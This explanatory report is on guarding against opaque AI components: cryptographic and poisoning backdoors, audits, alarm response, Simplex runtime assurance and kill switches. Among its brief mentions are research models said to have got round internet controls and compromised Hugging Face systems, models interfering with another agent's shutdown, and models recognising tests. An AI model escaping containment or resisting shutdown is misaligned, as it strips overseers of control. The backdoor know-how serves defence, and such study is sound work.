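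"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can plant a backdoor in any classifier, so that someone with a secret key can change its output by slightly altering the input. A customer who can only send inputs and read outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe and online banking relies on. Even a customer who obtains some inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot use them to make new ones. Accuracy tests do not help, because the altered classifier is just as accurate on ordinary inputs.

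In two simple kinds of network built on random features, a supplier can hide the defect even from a customer who has the weights and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The proofs that the defect stays hidden assume that certain mathematical problems, about lattices and clusters hidden in random graphs, are infeasible to solve. They do not cover language models trained in the usual way.

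The 2022 paper proves that such defects are possible but does not report one in a commercial product. Its theorems concern finding the defect in advance. A handler who rechecks a claim that triggered the defect can still see that the approval was wrong. But if fraudsters trigger the defect in one claim in 10,000, and handlers recheck 50 random approvals a day, they will take about 200 days on average to find the first such claim.

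Srivastava uses a related assumption to describe a model in which every input in use contains the trigger, but no feasible search by the tester could produce an input that contains it. This requires whoever prepares the live inputs to add a secret code to them, and the tester to be unable to generate valid codes. An insurer that prepares its own requests could resend some of them and observe the failure directly.

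### Removing a defect without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to defend against backdoors without first checking for them. To get the answer for a suspicious input, the user runs the model on random other inputs instead and calculates the answer from those outputs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers and drops everything above the last two digits, say, but gives a wrong result for 15 per cent of inputs. To add 37 and 45 safely, the user can:

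1. Pick a random number, such as 80.
2. Ask for 37 + 80, which gives 17.
3. Ask for 45 − 80, which gives 65.
4. Ask for 17 + 65, which gives 82, the correct sum.

All three questions depend on the random number, so corrupting the answer to 37 + 45 does not help an attacker. The three replies are all correct together about 61 per cent of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result.

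This works because the answers to different addition problems are related in known ways. For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The supplier cannot break this assumption by tampering with the model, because it is about the correct answers and not the model. The method needs only the model's outputs, so even a customer who rents the model could use it.

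An insurer might use this method to protect a model that estimates repair costs, if the costs were close to a linear function of the car's age, value and damage. Nobody has shown that correct decisions on written claims have such a structure. The method guarantees that the corrected answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a defect, but any single answer can still be wrong.

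### What access to the internals adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than outputs. Auditors with access to the weights can search for failures by calculating which small changes to an input would alter the output most. They can also study parts of the system separately, or retrain it briefly to reveal dormant abilities. Training data and the developer's internal test results help auditors decide what to test. Output tests alone can mislead, because a system may pass simple checks for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test cases can fix only those cases.

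A supplier that fears theft can keep the weights on its own machines, where auditors can run any analysis they like but cannot copy the model. Casper and colleagues describe such arrangements.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least test outputs, because such tests show how the actual system behaves and work for any kind of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since an auditor with full access can also test the outputs.

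Srivastava considers a tester with a detector that reads the model's internals and reports whether the current input has triggered the defect. Suppose it is right for 90 per cent of triggered claims and 90 per cent of the others, and it flags 18 per cent of live claims. If *t* is the true share of triggered claims, then

0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*) = 0.18,

so *t* is 10 per cent. Unlike the tests on old claims, this works even if the trigger never appeared before release.

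The method assumes that the tester has a good detector, knows how accurate it is and can run it on live inputs. Measuring that accuracy normally requires examples of triggered inputs, which the tester lacks. Srivastava's inference from the share of triggered claims to the model's error rate also fails. If the model decides the triggered 10 per cent of claims wrongly and the rest correctly, the paper's correction formulas give an error rate of about 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

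The insurer doesn't need the detector to estimate the error rate if handlers can recheck live claims. Rechecking about 740 random claims is enough to estimate the rate within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Under the paper's formula, this detector needs about 62,000 live inputs and as many test inputs to reach the same precision. A detector is more useful for decisions that nobody can recheck, or for holding back a suspicious claim before the insurer pays it.

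Inspecting a model's internals does not guarantee finding a defect either. The 2022 theorems include cases in which even a full description of the model does not reveal the defect, and a detector trained on known defects may miss a new kind.

### Controlling how the model is made

If the insurer cannot find a defect in a finished model, it can try to prevent anyone from planting one. It could train a small classifier itself, using its own random numbers. If a supplier does the training, it can in principle prove that it ran an agreed method correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers, and that producing it takes considerably more computing than the training alone. Such a proof helps less when the supplier contributes expertise as well as computers, because then there is no agreed method to check against.

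Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor from a finished model, and Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build one that survives it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor's trigger, but a supplier that knows the size or type of the noise can design the trigger to withstand it.

An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is much weaker, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker labels some examples according to a secret rule, and the model learns that rule in training. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

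Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the easy case, a number at one secret position in a list decided whether the input was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers, the attacked models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 per cent. In the other case, the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem, and both sets of models stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

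This is another single-author preprint, and its guarantee depends on getting representative examples of triggered inputs. When Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, the defender could usually reconstruct rules that required up to eight secret strings to appear together, but mostly failed at ten. The theorem also doesn't cover a supplier that edits the weights directly or tampers with the training randomness. It therefore helps an insurer that trains a model on labelled claims it bought, but not one that rents a finished model.

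### Proving which model ran

An audit protects the insurer only while the supplier keeps running the model that the auditor examined. The supplier can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, but it must also show that each answer came from those weights. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, so the insurer has to trust the processor's maker instead of the supplier. A cryptographic proof of the calculation removes the need to trust the maker, but for a large model, producing one takes far more computing than producing the answer. The statistical comparisons described earlier, which use a trusted copy of the model, take less computing than a proof but can miss small changes.

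All these methods establish which model is running, not whether it is any good. If the supplier planted a defect before the audit, the proof will correctly confirm that the defective model is running. Likewise, an identity check would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the cars tested on the rollers were the same cars that customers drove.

### Using a second model

The insurer can also send each claim to a second model from another supplier and refer the claim to a handler if either model refers it. If each model refers 10 per cent of claims, handlers read at most 20 per cent. A fraudster who knows a secret trigger for one model must then also get the claim past the other. The insurer can run this check without knowing the trigger and before it pays the claim.

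Both models may still misjudge a hard claim, but a trigger planted by one supplier should not make the other supplier's model fail. The protection is weaker if both suppliers started from the same published model, or if both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages. It also works only on claims that the second model would refer, so a fraudulent claim that both models classify as genuine will still get through.

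### Whether operators need to understand the component

Konrad and colleagues argue that nobody needs to explain a model's internals before using it in areas such as medicine or credit. They compare the model to a surgeon, since hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, results and the power to withdraw a licence rather than on inspecting the surgeon's brain. Konrad and colleagues consider an opaque model acceptable for a particular use if somebody can check its outputs independently and there is also monitoring, a responsible person, a way to appeal and a procedure for withdrawal.

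They also argue that understanding a model does not ensure control over it. They cite a clinical study in which hazards could be identified more reliably from the model's internals than from its answers, with a gap of 53 percentage points. A model can therefore give wrong advice even when it contains the correct information.

The comparison with surgeons assumes that past performance is a fair guide to future performance. This assumption fails for a model with a hidden trigger, whose record may be excellent until somebody uses the trigger. Konrad and colleagues grant that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, but they reject requiring it for every use. They also acknowledge that models that recognise tests can undermine checks based on trials and human judgement.

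Their proposal is a position paper, and its own evidence shows that the outside checks are often missing. Only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States (9 per cent) had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release. A regulator that accepts opacity in return for monitoring has to make sure the monitoring happens.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the operator can check every output before acting on it. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a reliable program verifies each step, a hidden defect in the model cannot make a false proof pass. The insurer can likewise check that a cited policy clause exists and that a payment is within the policy's limit. But it has no program that can check whether an approval was right. Handlers can recheck only a sample of approvals, so a defect that a fraudster seldom uses can be missing from the sample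 for months.

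## Choosing the response to an alarm

Some defects never set off an alarm. When an alarm does go off, stopping the component is often the wrong response. Real faults are rare, so even a good test can produce mostly false alarms.

### What an alarm means

Suppose the claims model develops a fault on 1 day in 1,000. A daily test has 90 per cent power and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over 100,000 days, there would be

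- 100 days with a fault, 90 of which set off the alarm
- 99,900 days without a fault, 999 of which set off the alarm.

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms come from a fault, so the probability of a fault after an alarm is about 8 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result directly:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.083.

The alarm still raises the probability from 0.1 to 8 per cent. If the insurer repeats the test on new claims, a second alarm raises it to 89 per cent, while a pass lowers it to 0.9 per cent. These last two figures assume that chance affects the two tests independently. But a storm that caused one false alarm would probably cause another, so the retest should use inputs that the weather doesn't change, such as the forty old claims.

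The probability that an alarm indicates a fault depends heavily on how common faults are. If they arise on 1 day in 100, the same alarm indicates a fault 48 per cent of the time. Faults are more likely after a supplier's update, so an alarm the next day deserves more weight than one in a quiet month. The insurer can improve its estimate by recording what caused each alarm.

### Comparing harm with the cost of an outage

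Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *H* the harm that a response prevents if the fault is real, and *C* the cost of the response. The insurer pays *C* whether or not there is a fault, but it saves *H* only if there is one. The response is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose the model decides 1,000 claims a day and approves 900. The insurer fears a fault that would raise the share of wrong approvals from 1 to 3 per cent, adding 18 wrong payments a day. If each costs $2,000, *H* is $36,000 a day. Without the model, handlers would have to read the other 900 claims too. At $20 a claim, *C* is $18,000 a day, so the insurer should hand all the claims to handlers only if a fault is at least 50 per cent likely.

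After one alarm, the expected harm from keeping the model running is 8.3 per cent of $36,000, or about $3,000 a day, and the model should stay in service. After a second alarm, the expected harm is about $32,000 a day, and the handlers should take over. If a more serious fault made 20 per cent of approvals wrong, *H* would be $342,000 and one alarm would be enough to justify the handlers taking over.

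If a retest takes an hour, leaving the component running during that hour costs about $124 on average, while giving the claims to handlers costs $750, so the insurer should retest the component before switching it off.

A false alarm can do harm that is easy to overlook. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) discusses a system on F-16 fighter jets that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. They could then lose all the protection it would have given later. For lift doors, a missed detection is worse than a false alarm, because someone may get hurt, whereas a false alarm at worst makes people take the stairs.

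### Responses short of stopping

The same rule can compare milder responses. The figures below are illustrative and assume that every replacement makes errors as often as the sound model:

| Response | Extra cost per day | Harm prevented per day if the fault is real | Worthwhile if a fault is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold payments for a day and retest | $900 | $36,000 | 2.5% |
| Roll back to the model's earlier version | $2,000 | $36,000 | 6% |
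| Let the model approve only small claims | $4,500 | $27,000 | 17% |
| Switch to written rules, with handlers for the rest | $8,000 | $36,000 | 22% |
| Send every claim to handlers | $18,000 | $36,000 | 50% |
| Stop deciding claims | $50,000 | $36,000 | Never |

Logging the alarm and reviewing it later takes so little effort that the insurer should do it every time. After one alarm, holding payments gives the largest expected benefit. But a hold is only a temporary measure, because claimants need their money and handlers must still recheck the held approvals if the fault proves real.

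Rolling back helps only if the new version caused the fault and the supplier still offers the old one. It would not have fixed the routing error in Anthropic's servers in 2025. After a second alarm, rolling back is better than switching to the written rules only if the insurer is at least about 80 per cent sure that the new version caused the fault.

Stopping altogether is worse than this fault, so it is never worthwhile here. For the more serious fault, stopping would be worthwhile if the probability of the fault were above 15 per cent and no less disruptive response were available.

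Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar series of steps in nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant. If the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps it running. A separate shutdown system acts if safety limits are violated. An emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive, so the limitation system is useful even though nobody relies on it for the final guarantee of safety.

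### Why automatic return can oscillate

After a fallback takes over, the system needs a rule for when the opaque component may return. A latched system stays on the fallback until it meets a separate release condition, such as a manual reset. An unlatched system switches back to the component as soon as the alarm condition ends.

Switching a model back on automatically can cause a cycle. Suppose the model starts citing nonexistent policy clauses in 3 per cent of its decisions, and the CUSUM chart described earlier detects this after about 480 claims, or half a day. Handlers take over, the invalid citations stop, and after a day without any, the software switches the model back on. The model is still faulty, so the alarm goes off again half a day later. If nobody intervenes, the faulty model will keep deciding about a third of all claims indefinitely.

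The model made no decisions on the clean day, so that day's results are evidence only about the handlers. The insurer should instead send the model copies of live claims and test its answers, without acting on them, before switching it back on. Even this can miss a fault that appears only under load, such as the one in AMD's random number generator, so a person should find the cause of the alarm before resetting the latch.

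In machines, rapid switching can also wear out parts and jolt passengers. One remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter limit for return than for the alarm. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies this to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A heading error counts as large once it exceeds 10 degrees, and continues to count as large until it falls to 8 degrees.

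A fallback that can handle only an emergency should not stay in control until a person resets it. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, for example, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

### The Simplex architecture

A fast-moving vehicle leaves no time for a retest or a meeting. Its engineers have to settle the response in advance, and the Simplex architecture is a standard way to do this. It has four parts:

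- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, which nobody has to prove safe
- a simple controller that engineers have verified
- a monitor that follows the state of the vehicle and the commands of the high-performance controller
- a switching rule that hands control to the simple controller while it can still recover.

*S3A* (2012) sums up the idea behind the Simplex architecture as "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems ran.

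*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones, and the switching rule relies on this distinction. A state is admissible if it violates no safety limit. It is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within the limits from then on. A car moving at full speed towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

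The monitor therefore only has to check whether the next command would take the vehicle out of the recoverable states, not estimate the probability of a fault. If the command would do so, the monitor switches, whether the cause is a broken network, a bad input or a reasonable plan that leaves too little safety margin.

### A braking example

Hobbs and colleagues use a car driving towards a wall to explain the rule. Let *d* be the distance to the wall in metres, *v* the speed in metres per second, *b* the deceleration under full braking and *τ* the delay before the brakes act. The car can stop in time if

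*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*).

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. Hobbs and colleagues leave out the delay. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 6 + 40 = 46 metres to stop.

Every tenth of a second, the monitor does the following:

1. It calculates the car's position and speed a tenth of a second later if the car carries out the network's command.
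2. If the car could still stop from there, the monitor lets the command through.
3. Otherwise, it applies the brakes now.

Suppose the car is 48 metres from the wall:

| Network's command | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 20.3 m/s | 45.99 m | 47.30 m | Brake now |
| Keep the same speed | 20.0 m/s | 46.00 m | 46.00 m | Allow |
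| Slow down at 2 m/s² | 19.8 m/s | 46.01 m | 45.14 m | Allow |

If the network outputs a command to accelerate, the monitor brakes at once and the car stops 2 metres from the wall. If the monitor braked only when the wall was 10 metres away, the car would still hit it at 19 metres per second.

Full braking is a harsh response to a slightly unsafe command. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change the command as little as safety requires. Here, a filter would replace the command to accelerate with one to hold a steady speed.

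The calculation depends on how accurately the engineers know what the fallback can do. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared, the car hits the wall at 12 metres per second, even though the monitor followed its rule. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule is limited by how engineers characterise the states from which the fallback can recover. The monitor switches too late if they overestimate this set of states and needlessly if they underestimate it.

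Engineers can work out the region in advance for a car and a wall. This may be infeasible for more complicated systems, so the monitor simulates the fallback from the current state instead. Hobbs and colleagues note that the simulation becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs.

Simulation also allows the use of a fallback that nobody has verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks at runtime. If the fallback cannot produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed the check. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the researchers could still prove that the aircraft would not collide.

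All these guarantees depend on the monitor working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the monitor and the simple controller must run correctly in every control cycle, so they can't protect the system if the operating system they share with the network fails. *S3A* describes moving both to a separate processor. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (2020), de Niz adds that the untrusted component must not be able to alter the monitor's memory or delay its commands, since a correct command that arrives late can still cause a crash.

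### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Its best-known success is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the opaque component is the pilot. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

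In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. Neither the monitor nor the fallback uses machine learning, so the record supports the architecture but not its use with a neural network.

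The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery and turn the system off.

To define a needless recovery, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery is not needless if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still succeed, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

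ASTM's standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft, first published in 2017, lets an aircraft use a complex function that nobody can fully verify, provided that a verified monitor can switch to a verified fallback. An aircraft may have several fallbacks, for example one to avoid the ground and another to stay inside permitted airspace. These can conflict. One solution is to deal with the most dangerous threat first, so an aircraft may climb to avoid a hill even if that takes it out of permitted airspace.

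*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), on safety filters for the VISTA F-16 test aircraft, notes that runtime assurance can supervise both complex flight controllers and human pilots.

### NASA's design for a neural network

Researchers at NASA and Boeing have adapted the standard to an AI component. Their example, run in a flight simulator, is an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and a simple controller steers.

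He and colleagues first looked for conditions in which the system fails, then turned them into rules for the monitor. They counted a run as a success if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centre line, and found that the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. They had trained the network on images from 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. He and Schumann (2024) describe a later version in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. Its monitor allows the system to run from 9 a.m. to 2.30 p.m., although performance drops after 2 p.m.

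Simulated dirt on the camera lens did little harm in most places, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the system fail. A monitor that reacted to any dirt would cause many false alarms, so the one in the study reacts only to dirt in those critical areas.

The later design has a second network, which performs worse overall but handles dirt better. If the first network becomes unsuitable, the monitor switches to the second. If neither is suitable, it switches to a conventional fallback, such as estimating the position from speed and direction, or stopping and contacting a remote operator. Another rule limits how often the system may switch back and forth.

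The monitor ignores brief errors because the steering controller corrects them and reacting to each one would cause too many false alarms. For example, it allows a large heading error to last up to ten seconds. In that time, an aircraft moving at the permitted top speed of 5 metres per second with a heading error of 10 degrees could drift almost 9 metres sideways, or about 28 of the 40 feet allowed.

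These results show where the networks fail, which helps in writing the rules. Neither paper measures how often the complete system switches in time or how often it switches needlessly, so the design has no record comparable to Auto GCAS's.

### When no state is safe

Simplex needs a state that the fallback can reach and maintain. The system may keep moving in that state. Hobbs and colleagues mention aircraft that circle in clear airspace and spacecraft that enter a safe orbit.

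Stopping a car in traffic can be dangerous, and a car can do harm without hitting anything. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. They also cite tests in which automatic emergency braking gave some protection against running into the car in front, but none when cars crossed paths at a junction. If every available response can cause harm, the operator can only compare the expected harm of each, without a guarantee.

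### When nothing simple can do the work

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller can meet the requirements by itself, because the extra parts add cost and can fail. Runtime assurance therefore suits tasks where a simple fallback, such as braking, is too limited for normal work but good enough in an emergency.

Most language-model work has no such fallback. A short program can't judge, even badly, whether a claimant's account of a burglary fits the policy. Written rules can settle some claims, and the rest have to go to people.

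However, the insurer may not have enough claims handlers. Suppose they normally read 100 referred claims a day and could manage 400. If all 1,000 daily claims go to them, the backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 3,000 after a five-day outage. Once referrals return to 100 a day, the handlers can clear 300 claims of the backlog each day, so they need another ten days to finish. The cost of $20 a claim used above is then far too low.

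The insurer can still apply the principle of acting while recovery is possible, with the wait before payment taking the place of the braking distance. It can reverse a wrong approval until the money leaves the account. If the chart needs about half a day to detect a fault and the insurer waits a full day before paying, the insurer can usually recheck the wrong approvals in time.

### When the fallback shares the fault

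A fallback is little help if it fails for the same reason as the component it replaces. If the main model and the fallback each fail on 1 per cent of claims, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 claim in 10,000. If a tenth of each one's failures have a common cause, both fail on about 1 claim in 900.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe self-driving car designs in which a safety system checks each planned movement against the car's picture of its surroundings. If the main perception system built that picture and missed a pedestrian, the safety system misses the pedestrian too. Giving the safety system its own sensors and perception software makes this less likely, but its picture can then differ from the main system's and cause false alarms.

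In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had three kinds of sensors and first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it never worked out where she was heading. Having several sensors did not help, because the software combined their results badly.

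Two language models can share a fault. If they were trained on the same web pages, they may have learned the same mistake about flood cover. If they come from one supplier, they may also run on the same servers. In 2025 a compiler bug at Anthropic affected Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3, so a customer who switched from one to the other might still have been affected.

The insurer can check for shared faults before it needs the fallback by sending it claims that the main model got wrong. If the fallback repeats 12 of 30 errors, about 40 per cent of the failures are shared, though with so few claims the true figure could be from 23 to 59 per cent. At 40 per cent, switching would prevent only about $21,600 of the $36,000 daily harm. If the fallback costs an extra $1,000 a day, switching is still worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above about 5 per cent. But the insurer should keep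 testing after the switch and have handlers recheck the kinds of claim that both models get wrong.

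## Building an off switch and proving that it works

A fallback helps only if the operator can stop the component it replaces. Suppose the insurer now uses an agent that reads claims, approves them and sends payment instructions to the bank. The agent runs on the insurer's servers but calls a rented model on the supplier's servers to decide each step. The insurer could stop the agent at several points, but stopping it at any of them would also stop other things.

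### Where to cut

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe possible switches at many levels, from software down to the hardware and buildings. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. For the insurer's agent, the levels are roughly these:

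| Level | Who holds the switch | Effect on the agent | What else it takes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The insurer | The program ends | Other tasks in the same program |
| Credentials and tools | The insurer, or the bank | The agent runs but cannot pay | Any software that shares the login |
| Network | The insurer, or its network provider | The agent cannot reach the model or the bank | Everything else that uses the same connection |
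| Serving infrastructure | The model's supplier, or its cloud company | The model stops answering | Possibly every other customer of the model |
| Chip | The data centre's operator | Some of the machines running the model stop | Other work on those chips |
| Power | The data centre's operator, or the electricity company | The whole site stops | Every customer and service at the site |

Most levels allow both a narrow and a broad cut. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Broader cuts cause more collateral damage, and lower levels are not necessarily more reliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single plug turns them off. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) says a power cut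 is a poor off switch partly because data centres have backup systems that keep work going through an outage.

Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone has to know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which step would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that step and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The insurer can write most of this down in advance. If the agent starts paying bad claims, the first step is to revoke its bank login. The agent can still draft decisions for handlers.

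An agent that has broken out of its environment may have to be cut off in several places at once, because ending one process would not stop an agent that had started others elsewhere. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's research models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If a model's weights are public, no supplier can switch off every copy.

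Many operators have no workable switch at any level. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop* (2026) found no usable stop in roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 AI incidents, though in most of these the missing element was legal, not technical.

### Actions already on their way

Stopping the agent does not cancel the instructions it has already sent. If the agent approves 900 claims a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and the bank takes two hours to complete a payment, about 75 payments are in progress at any moment. When the insurer ends the agent's process, the bank will still complete all 75 unless someone asks it not to. An opinion piece in Gulf News uses a similar payment example and warns that a quiet dashboard can make it look as if the problem has ended while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

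The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on part of this problem on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) reports that the NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC warns that this may take more than stopping the AI process, and recommends controls that rapidly restrict network access and cut the link between agents and the model. These controls prevent new actions but don't reverse completed ones, such as a payment that the bank has already accepted.

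The insurer therefore needs a separate procedure for each stage of a payment. It can delete instructions that are still in its own queue, ask the bank to cancel pending ones, and try to recover completed ones from the recipients. The one-day hold described earlier makes this much easier, because most payments are then still in the queue. Emails can't be recalled once they are sent, and someone has to find and correct changes to customer records.

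A restarted agent may send a payment twice if it stopped after sending the payment but before recording it. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference and have the bank reject any repeat. A sudden stop can also leave a task half done, for example with a customer's old address deleted and the new one not yet saved. Staff have to find such cases before the agent resumes.

### Permission that lapses

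The simplest off switch stops the component when it receives a signal. If the network fails or the server that sends the signal crashes, the component keeps running. The alternative is to give the component permission to run that expires unless renewed, so that either failure stops it.

A watchdog timer works this way. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that restarts a computer when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the counter, so the computer restarts if the software freezes. An expiring credential does the same for an agent. The insurer could give the agent a bank login that lasts a few minutes, and have a separate program issue a new one as long as all is well. The NCSC advises giving agents' credentials the shortest viable lifetime.

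How long a login should last depends on how often renewals fail. Suppose the program renews the login every 5 minutes and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If a login lasts 6 minutes, a single failure stops the agent, which will happen about 105 times a year. If it lasts 11 minutes, the agent stops only after two failures in a row, or about once in ten years. But the agent can then keep paying claims for up to 11 minutes after the insurer stops renewing the login, and would approve about seven in that time. These estimates assume that failures are independent. If the renewal program goes down for 15 minutes, the agent will stop however reliable the individual attempts are.

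A watchdog that the component resets by itself shows only that the component is running, so the insurer's program should renew the login only if the latest self-tests have passed, and refuse if any results are missing. The bank, or a gateway in front of it, has to check the expiry time, because the agent's own program might ignore it. Some services check a login only when a connection opens, so the insurer must also make sure that existing connections close. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC counts open sessions, keys and passwords among the things that determine how much damage an agent can do.

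### Keeping the component away from its switch

An off switch that relies on the component to carry out the stop can fail when the component malfunctions. For example, a model that is misreading its instructions may also misread "stop" typed into its conversation. If the agent's program checks for a stop command only between steps, the command does nothing while the program is stuck partway through one.

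As with the monitor in a Simplex system, the switch must therefore be out of the component's reach, with its own server, login and network route. If staff log in to it through the same service the agent uses, a fault in that service could lock staff out while the agent keeps running. Turner describes another useful arrangement from the NCSC's advice, in which a proxy adds the credentials to each request after it leaves the agent. The agent never holds the bank login, so it cannot copy that login to another machine, and the insurer can cut off the agent's payments at the proxy.

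*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines whether a machine could have a reason of its own to leave its off switch alone. It models a robot that wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 to the human and a bad one −10, and the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always allows good plans and stops bad ones, proposing the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot does best to propose it.

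People make mistakes, however. If the human misjudges the plan with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 40 per cent. In this example, the robot prefers waiting to acting if the human's error rate is lower than the chance that the plan is bad. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan will wait only for a human who errs less than once in 100 times. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that a robot too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to defer.

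The game assumes that the robot's only aim is to satisfy the human, which an operator cannot confirm without inspecting the model. It is therefore a reason to train models to be uncertain about what people want, but it does not replace an independent switch. Financial Express describes controlled experiments in which some current models interfered with the shutdown of another AI agent, although this does not show that deployed systems would do so.

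### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program that nobody stopped for 45 minutes. The program was ordinary software that Knight ran itself, so its staff had far more access to it than a customer has to a rented model. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

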